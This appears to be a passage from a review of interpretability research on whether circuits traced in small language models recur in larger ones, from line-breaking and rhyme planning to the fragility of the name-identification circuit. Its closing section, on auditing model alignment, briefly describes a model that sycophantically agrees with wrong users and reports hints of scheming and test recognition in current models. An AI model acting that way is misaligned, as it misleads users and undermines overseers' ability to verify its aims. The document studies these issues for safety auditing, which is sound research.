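When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the important attention heads attend to the option where "correct answer" features are active. Moving those features to a wrong option changed the answer. This fits the option-choosing heads found in Chinchilla and open models, and the correctness signals that Wong and colleagues found after each option. But error terms hid how Haiku recognises that 1945 is correct.

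### Haiku and a smaller model

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether Haiku uses the same features in different languages by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, shared features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, and language-specific features then help select the word. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in whichever language the question used, though the features had to be set to about four times their normal strength. The researchers compare these features to function vectors.

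To measure sharing more broadly, they took paragraphs on many topics, translated them, and counted the features active in both versions:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. Overlap between languages was highest in the middle layers. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

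The two models differ in representation as well as in the number of components, but comparing only two models can't show that size caused the difference in representation. The measure also depends on how finely each transcoder divides a concept. Two features for the same idea, one per language, would count as no overlap even if the model used them in the same way.

For addition, the two models that Ameisen and colleagues compared differed less. The 18-layer model had families of features similar to Haiku's but less precise. It got 98.6% of two-digit sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

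### Counting characters to break a line

Text in emails, court rulings and source code often has a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a model that receives only tokens has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku does this for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

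The team used attribution graphs to outline how Haiku decides where to break a line. Ten features in the early layers represent the position in the line. Each is active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen further along the line. Together, the features trace a curve. When the team averaged the residual stream at each of 150 positions, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and the curve resembled a helix in the first three. Removing those six dimensions had a noticeable effect only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity in them with the average for a different character count changed where Haiku broke the line.

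In later steps, some heads rotate the curve for the current position to line it up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset, so they attend strongly when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Several heads with different offsets together give the number of characters left. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

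Small models can also break lines, so they can be compared with large models on this task. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where one belonged. It also scored how well a linear readout recovered the position in the line, with 1 being perfect.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Position readout (R²) |
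|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 19.7% | |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 |

Pythia 410M predicts line breaks far better than GPT-2 XL, a model more than three times its size. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text in training matters more than size. Pythia 160M represents position in the line about as clearly as Pythia 410M but predicts far fewer line breaks, so the smaller model may lack a later step, such as comparing the position with the line width.

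The averages again formed curves in the better models, though usually in three dimensions instead of six, and the clearest signal was in layers 3 to 18 instead of the first two. T-Tech didn't intervene on the curves, and because every line had the same width, its experiment can't separate characters used from characters left. The experiment therefore supports a shared representation but doesn't test the rest of Haiku's algorithm.

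The geometry doesn't extend to every kind of count either. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity locally from the token, but not when it had to combine information across positions or extract it from meaning.

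### Comparing graphs with small-model circuits

The name circuit in GPT-2 small describes an average over many sentences, whereas an attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, and its features can change with the wording. Of the 27 features in the language-independent part of the "opposite of small" circuit, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

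How researchers group the features therefore partly determines whether two graphs show the same mechanism. The graphs can support the claim that Haiku shares a motif or an algorithm with a smaller model, such as the two steps of induction, but they can't show that the two models have the same specific circuit or that the mechanism explains the same share of a task in each.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now apply the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making attribution graphs of open models, which requires pretrained transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end AI chip, takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B, where the transcoder has more features and uses more training text.

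Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead look for one circuit per task, in models with up to nine billion parameters. They record activity over many inputs and use sparse regression to find which earlier components best predict each later one. On a benchmark that includes the name task, the method recovered circuits of heads and MLP layers about as accurately as intervention-based methods, with less computation. It also works on features, which brings the results closer to the task-level circuits from small models. But regression on recorded activity finds dependencies that may not be causal, so researchers would still have to confirm the connections by ablation or patching.

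## Mechanisms reported only in larger models

Researchers first found some mechanisms in models with billions of parameters, and they know of no counterpart in a model the size of GPT-2 small. There are three possible reasons:

- Small models can't do the task.
- Small models do the task in another way.
- Nobody has looked for the mechanism in small models.

Some mechanisms may have been reported only in larger models because researchers haven't studied small ones enough. For example, the circuit that links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin became known from work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that circuits for such multi-step questions look similar in Gemma 2 2B. To find out whether size is the reason in a given case, researchers have to check whether a small model can do the task and, if it can, whether patching reveals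 the same components.

### Rules about arbitrary words

Suppose a prompt contains "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", followed by "cup map", and the model has to predict the next word. The third word of each group repeats the first, so the answer is "cup". An ordinary induction head can't predict it, because "map" has not occurred before.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on problems like this, made of random tokens so that the model couldn't rely on familiar phrases. After two examples, the model was right 95% of the time. The team found three types of attention head that work in sequence, from early to late layers.

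| Type of head | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Second "cat", second "sun" | First "cat", first "sun" | Records which earlier item in the group this one repeats |
| Symbolic induction | End of the prompt | Second "cat", second "sun" | Brings forward the rule "repeat the first item" |
| Retrieval | End of the prompt | "cup" | Copies the word |

The main test used pairs of prompts with the same right answer. In this example, the second prompt would be "dog cat cat", "pen sun sun", "map cup". The third word now repeats the second, so the answer is still "cup". If the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads carry the rule rather than the word, patching their output from the second prompt into the first should make the model favour "map", which is wrong in both prompts, and it did.

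Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the right answer's probability to zero. Ablating low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only once almost all the heads were ablated. The heads' output carries some information about the particular tokens, so it is not purely abstract. But a classifier trained to identify the rule on problems with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on problems with entirely different tokens.

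Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, were almost always right after ten examples, and all of them had the three types of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly, and there was no robust evidence that they had symbol abstraction heads.

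GPT-2 therefore can't do the task, but size may not be the reason. The largest GPT-2 model is only slightly smaller than Gemma 2 2B, which is five years newer and was trained on far more text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training data could explain the difference. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit are also similar to the missing symbol abstraction heads, though no study appears to have compared the two. If they are the same motif, GPT-2 has the component but lacks the later heads or connections that would use it for this task.

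Poor accuracy doesn't prove that a circuit is absent. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples, and found that the circuit worked even when accuracy was low. Patching activity from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them raised accuracy from 1% to 56%.

Very small models can also learn abstract rules if they are trained entirely on them. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model learned to continue abstract templates. The full mechanism found in Llama needs at least three layers because each stage uses the output of the one before, so the two-layer model must do its task in another way.

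### Inducing a function

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for 3+3, for which the answer that fits the pattern is 7. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, could follow the pattern to some extent, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

The team used path patching to trace the extra step in Gemma 2 9B. They propose that after reading "1+1=", the model has prepared the ordinary sum, 2, so the 3 that follows is unexpected. At that 3, previous-token heads attend to the equals sign and record the discrepancy. At the end of the prompt, "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers and bring forward the operation "add one". Heads in the last two layers then probably combine this operation with the ordinary sum of 3 and 3.

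To test this, the team replaced the output of six function induction heads with their output on a prompt of true sums. Accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

Several heads each perform part of the operation. For a digit x, one head raises the logit of x + 1, another lowers the logit of x, and a third raises the logits of all digits above x. When the team added the output of nine such heads to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a digit, the combined outputs favoured the next digit up.

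The six heads also help Gemma shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer or encode letters in a simple cipher, although other components contribute too. They are less useful when the extra step applies only under certain conditions, as in base-8 addition. Among 100 base-8 sums where both digits of the base-10 answer needed correcting, the model corrected both in only 16.

Ye and colleagues found the same groups of heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, though the final group was weaker in Mistral. They tested no model with fewer than seven billion parameters, so the lack of a reported counterpart in smaller models may only mean that nobody has looked for one.

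### What the two mechanisms take from induction

Both new mechanisms keep the two-step layout of token-level induction but carry something other than a token.

| | Token induction | Symbolic induction | Function induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head records | The previous token | Which earlier item this one repeats | How the answer differs from the expected one |
| Later head attends to | The token that followed last time | The last item of each example | The answer in each example |
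| Later head brings forward | That token | A rule such as "repeat the first item" | An operation such as "add one" |

Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from token induction heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, heads' symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with their token induction scores, but 0.86 with their function vector scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. This also suggests how a function vector might arise, with early heads computing the relation within each example and later heads collecting it across examples.

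In Llama 2 7B, function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31 and don't overlap with the known function vector heads, which are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction is a version of the function vector mechanism that models use in late layers when one step depends on the result of an earlier one.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line.

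When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. When they injected features for "green", Haiku ended the line with that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning of this kind into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the preceding words so that they lead up to the later one. The Haiku experiment shows both. A model that only plans forward could write most of the line ignoring the rhyme and then fit in a rhyming word at the end.

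### Whether smaller models plan ahead

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave nearly the same prompt to Gemma 2 2B, and the small model did the task in a different way. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and the researchers found no feature that met their criteria for planning.

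The same model does plan on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promotes "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote that digit, and suppressing it made the model close the bracket early and leave out the sorting rule. Of 60 problems the model solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified.

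Hanna and Ameisen tested a shorter kind of planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to produce "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always produced "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes produced "an" when it was right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

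Features for the upcoming noun helped cause the models to choose "an". Suppressing these features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the errors in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Those two models therefore seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate enough of the features.

The results for couplets were different. In the larger Qwen3 models, features for a sound such as "-ayed" are active at the end of the first line, and near the end of the second line the model attends back to them and produces a matching word. Replacing these features changed the rhyme in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, which shows forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to predict, so there was little sign of backward planning.

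In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activity between first lines with two different rhymes, then added it at the end of a new first line. Shifting the activity towards rhymes in "-ight" changed Gemma 2 9B's second line in one couplet from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

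The team then removed the first line and the final word, and had each model complete the remaining text. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, though the effect was weaker in small models. This test is probably more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, which left the first line and the altered rhyme features in place, so the model could get the rhyme from these whether or not the second line led up to it.

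Most of the models in Maar and colleagues' study responded only to changes in activity at the last word of the first line. Such a change is close to replacing the word, so any model that can rhyme should respond to it. Changing the activity at the line break, where the plan was in Haiku, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. At every layer, they patched in activity from a first line with a different ending and counted how often the second line then rhymed with that ending.

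| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the line break to hold rhyme information. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 moved most of that information to the line break from the last word before it. In the other models that can rhyme, later tokens got the rhyme directly from that word. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

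In all three families, a simple classifier could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break more easily in larger models. This was true even of Llama 3.1 70B, which doesn't use that information there, so the classifier alone would have given a misleading answer.

Size alone can't explain these results, because a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't. Planning also doesn't begin at a single size. It appears at one billion parameters by Maar and colleagues' measure, but reliable planning for "an" required 14 billion parameters in Qwen3.

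### Familiar parts and movable thresholds

Most of these mechanisms are new arrangements of known motifs. Symbolic induction heads are function vector heads applied to a particular task. Retrieval heads, much like name movers, copy a word that earlier heads have selected, and symbol abstraction heads may be a form of duplicate-token head. Function induction has the same structure as token induction, and Qwen3 finds rhymes by attending to an earlier line. Backward planning, in which a representation of a later word shapes the words before it, is the best candidate for a new mechanism. None of the small-model circuits works this way, but their tasks, predicting one name or one year, do not require planning.

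Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might appear late. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the error doesn't make the next prediction harder. A model therefore tends to learn simpler and more common patterns first, and a small one may have no capacity left for planning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, should reward planning more.

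The effects of further training fit this explanation. Models generally scored higher on Maar and colleagues' planning measures after being trained to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B already planned before this training, but sometimes planned for the wrong token. At that stage, it solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 that involved planning. As with multiple-choice questions, the size at which an ability appears depends on how much the training rewards it.

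## Whether the small-model circuits were sound to begin with

When a circuit from a small model doesn't turn up in a larger one, the difference in size is only one possible explanation. The original account may have been wrong, or right only for the prompts and measurements that produced it. In either case, it would also fail in the small model under slightly different conditions. Flawed methods can also make transfer look better than it is, for example if a search finds much the same components whatever the task.

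### Strict tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: induction in a toy model, name identification and choosing a later year in GPT-2 small, and completing variable names in Python documentation in a four-layer model. The team used three strict tests:

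- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: after ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
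|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are demanding, and a useful approximation could fail all of them. On a looser test, both GPT-2 small circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the team didn't measure how often that test misses a real dependence.

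### Prompts that break the stated algorithm

Wang and colleagues described the name circuit as discarding any name that appears twice and outputting the one left over. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts where this rule can't work. One version inserts "Mary was happy" just before John gives somebody a drink, so both names appear twice and the rule leaves no name to output. In another, "Mary" appears three times.

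| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did worse on the new prompts but still favoured the right name. The circuit did better than the full model, even though it should have failed.

This happens because the original circuit includes only one route into the heads that detect repeats, from the second "John", and researchers test the circuit by mean-ablating every other route, including the one from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John" and suppresses that name, which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice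 as much as to "Mary". The other three S-inhibition heads attend more to "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model still gets the answer right.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The circuit needed 10 more connections than the original 110 when "Mary" appeared twice, and 20 more when it appeared three times. With these additions, its faithfulness was 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. The model also did better when "Mary" came first, and one previous-token head attended much more strongly to whichever name came first.

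The heads and their connections therefore generalise better than the rule Wang and colleagues used to summarise them. If someone had first tried these prompts on a larger model, they might have blamed the model's size for a failure that also occurs in GPT-2 small.

Circuits for other tasks may depend more on the prompt. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number, then measured how much every connection in Gemma 2 2B mattered for each kind. All 64 shared some important components. But sums with a much longer first number formed a different group from sums with a much longer second number, and swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate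 distinct circuits. A circuit averaged over several templates may therefore not describe any of them well, and the paper recommends searching for each circuit separately.

### What a head does outside the task

Researchers usually name a head after its behaviour on one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

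Induction heads held up well. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match on looser similarities. In a poem, for example, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query and key matched on the vowel sound, and it copied the line break as an ordinary induction head copies a token. Other heads matched words across languages, or an aunt with an uncle.

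The head that helps Haiku measure line width has three unrelated behaviours. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, the behaviour it is named for. It also links the two parts of a long word and the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". Plots of its queries, keys and outputs show three separate clusters. When linking the parts of a year, it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that is unexplained even though the head is fairly simple.

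A head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions gave a different result. None of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the speaker in a dialogue or the label for a sentiment. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one broad behaviour, but they examined only a few examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

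Another head shows how controlled prompts can mislead. The team wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of them is actually in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the misplaced city than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, where in some cases all the places were in the same region and in others there were no places at all. A researcher who studied only the 185 sentences would have given the head a label that covered only part of what it does.

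The same problem affects labels in smaller models. Tigges and colleagues described one head in Pythia 160M as a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked this head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A familiar label is therefore weak evidence that two heads do the same thing. This doesn't undermine the main result from the Pythia models, because the three scores that Tigges and colleagues used for the algorithm don't include previous-token heads.

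Groups of heads seem more reliable than the labels. Haklay and colleagues swapped the matrices of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, on the assumption that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They scored how much closer heads were to their own group than to other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups in GPT-2 small's name circuit scored 0.21, and random groups scored −0.28. In Pythia 160M the scores were 0.10 and −0.24. The groups are far from perfect, but they reflect real similarities between heads.

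Checking labels on ordinary text has become easier. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the tool now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. AI agents could do some of the checking, but they may have memorized the published answers. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads and roles in the name circuit from memory, so its agreement with the original paper wouldn't be independent confirmation.

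### Components that every task uses

A circuit may be essential for a task only because the model needs those components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this with six tasks, including addition, name identification and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the 10% of components that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then calculated

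specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

They did this once with whole heads and MLP layers and once with single neurons.

| Circuit made of | Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

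Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but most of their neurons changed from one example to the next. Circuits made of learned features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neuron circuits.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP layers. Many of these layers probably do general processing that any task needs, so the result implies less about the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which consists only of heads. Merullo and colleagues' comparison in GPT-2 medium also suggests that circuits are at least partly specific to their tasks, because the name circuit there overlapped far more with the circuit for a similar task than with the circuit for an unrelated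 one. Lack of specificity is likely to be worst in circuits found by automated searches that can include entire MLP layers.

The choice of search method also affects which circuit is found. Two automated methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used one method on a small model and another on a large one could therefore find less similarity between their circuits for the same task than between circuits for two different tasks in a single model.

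*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also gives a more favourable interpretation, in which models learn general operations and reuse them for many tasks. The shared components would then be worth studying in their own right. This interpretation fits the evidence for recurring motifs, but it doesn't help show that a particular circuit explains a particular task.

### How the score depends on the ablation

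Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% faithfulness applies to one way of testing the name circuit. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, and ablated the circuit's own heads at all positions where they have no assigned role. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the positions kept separate, the median was well over 100%.
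- Replacing the average activity with activity from another prompt lowered the score.
- Letting each head in the circuit work at every position, instead of only at its assigned ones, also changed the result.

Even the order of averaging changes a circuit's score. In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Real scores also vary widely between prompts, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

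Shi and colleagues also found that, when they ablated with activity from corrupted prompts, ablating only the name circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

Miller and colleagues argue that many of these choices have no single correct answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. They showed this effect in compiled models, where three automated searches seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. The supposedly correct circuit was based on zero ablation, while the searches replaced the original activity with activity from other prompts. Once both used the same kind of ablation, all three searches recovered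 the circuit perfectly.

The seven earlier studies the team compared all used different ablation procedures. A lower score in a larger model is therefore evidence about the effect of size only if the researchers tested both models the same way.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates.

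Starting from a proposed algorithm didn't solve the problem. The team tested two algorithms, and 159 ways of matching them to the network's activity passed every intervention, including at least one for each algorithm. Studies of large models that use the same strategy, such as the work on belief tracking, may have the same problem.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

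It is unclear how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on a circuit, whereas a language model must use the same components for a huge number of tasks. The test also checked only whether each circuit worked alone, not whether removing it would stop the full network from working. Adding that requirement would presumably rule out many of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between toy networks and language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

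They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If two circuits both predict how the model will respond to an intervention, either may be good enough for controlling it. Uniqueness matters more for transfer, because two teams could report different circuits in a small and a large model even if both models contain both circuits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that in GPT-2 small, the importance of components in the name and later-year tasks varies between inputs even when researchers measure it exactly. Any search that averages over a limited set of prompts can therefore give a different circuit when the prompts change. The paper suggests that a stable core may remain while less important connections appear in some circuits and not others, but it couldn't test this because its measures gave every connection equal weight.

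### What benchmarks can fix

One response is to standardise the tests. *MIB* fixes the tasks, the corrupted prompts and the scoring, and keeps some test data private. Instead of judging one circuit, it measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of its scores is

distance from the model = area between the faithfulness curve and a line at 1

On the name task, circuits found by a gradient-based search called EAP-IG scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, where zero is a perfect score and random circuits scored about 0.7. This is good evidence that the research method transfers across that range of sizes, at least for an easy task. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits found by the same search scored 0.22.

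The benchmark also includes a model that its developers trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, so researchers can check whether a search finds the right connections. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. Patching connections one by one scored 0.28, possibly because it was so slow that the team used fewer examples.

Newer methods address instability more directly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several searches and filtering out components with unstable effects each improved benchmark results. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a method called CEAP found circuits that changed no more than EAP-IG's, and sometimes less, when the researchers drew new prompts. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Pythia 2.8B.

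Benchmarks make results comparable, but a good score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one or that its description is right. When a model's true circuit isn't already known, the score still measures how well the proposed circuit imitates the full model under one kind of ablation.

### Which findings stand up

The induction circuit has the strongest support. The toy version passed two of the three strict tests. Induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do recognisably the same thing on ordinary text, although many of them match meanings or sounds instead of exact tokens.

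The name circuit's heads and main connections are sounder than the summary of what they do. They remain when the prompt changes, and there is some independent evidence for the groups of heads. The rule about discarding repeated names is too simple, and larger models should not have to meet the 87% figure.

The later-year circuit is less well supported. It does much better than a random circuit, but about half of its connections are unnecessary. Hanna and colleagues had already found that it gives wrong answers when the end year comes first.

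When researchers apply one test to several sizes of the same model, flaws in the original circuits can't easily explain the resulting trends, such as the growing importance of function vector heads and the weaker self-repair in larger Pythia models. A faulty test could produce such a trend only if its errors changed with size. Comparisons between separate papers are most at risk, because the prompts, the search method and the ablation often change along with the model.

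## What partial transfer is worth for checking large models

Much of the interest in circuits comes from the hope of checking what a trained system is aiming at before anyone relies on it. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, argues that a circuit diagram of a model would let people predict how it will act in new situations and audit its alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intended) with high confidence. Tracing every circuit in a large model from scratch would take far too long, so a library of small-model circuits looks like a shortcut. Researchers would trace each circuit once in a small model, where experiments are easier to run, and then only have to recognise it in the large one.

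### The argument premise by premise

The shortcut depends on five premises.

| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The library describes each small-model circuit correctly |
| Recurrence | The large model contains the same circuits, with the same connections |
| Coverage | Those circuits produce nearly all of the behaviour under audit |
| Goals | Circuits of this kind determine what the system is aiming at |
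| Stability | The same circuits stay in control on prompts that nobody has tested |

Partial transfer weakens both recurrence and coverage, but weaker coverage is the more serious problem. If a large model lacks a connection that the library lists, path patching can show the auditor that the entry doesn't apply. If the model has the whole circuit but also relies on something else, the circuit can pass every check and the auditor may never look for the rest.

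Suppose an auditor wants to know why a large model tends to agree with users who are wrong (all numbers are invented). In a small model, a few heads find the opinion in the user's message and copy it into the answer. The large model has heads of the same types with the same connections. It agrees with the user in 40 of 100 test conversations, and in 26 after the auditor ablates those heads, so the circuit accounts for 14 of the 40 cases, or 35%. Self-repair may be hiding a larger contribution, but the auditor still can't say what produces the other 26 cases. The cause could be a habit of politeness or an aim of winning the user's trust. If the auditor found no such heads, that wouldn't rule out the behaviour, because a large model may produce it with components that no small model has.

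A library can therefore support the claim that a mechanism is present. To verify a model's aims, an auditor also has to show that nothing else in the model directs it towards a different goal.

Accuracy and stability are already doubtful within a single small model, so size isn't their main problem. The goals premise is mostly untested, because the library's entries cover tasks such as completing a name or a sum. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes that current models, unlike earlier ones, show hints of scheming and of recognising when they are being tested. Researchers can't trace a scheming circuit in a small model that never schemes.

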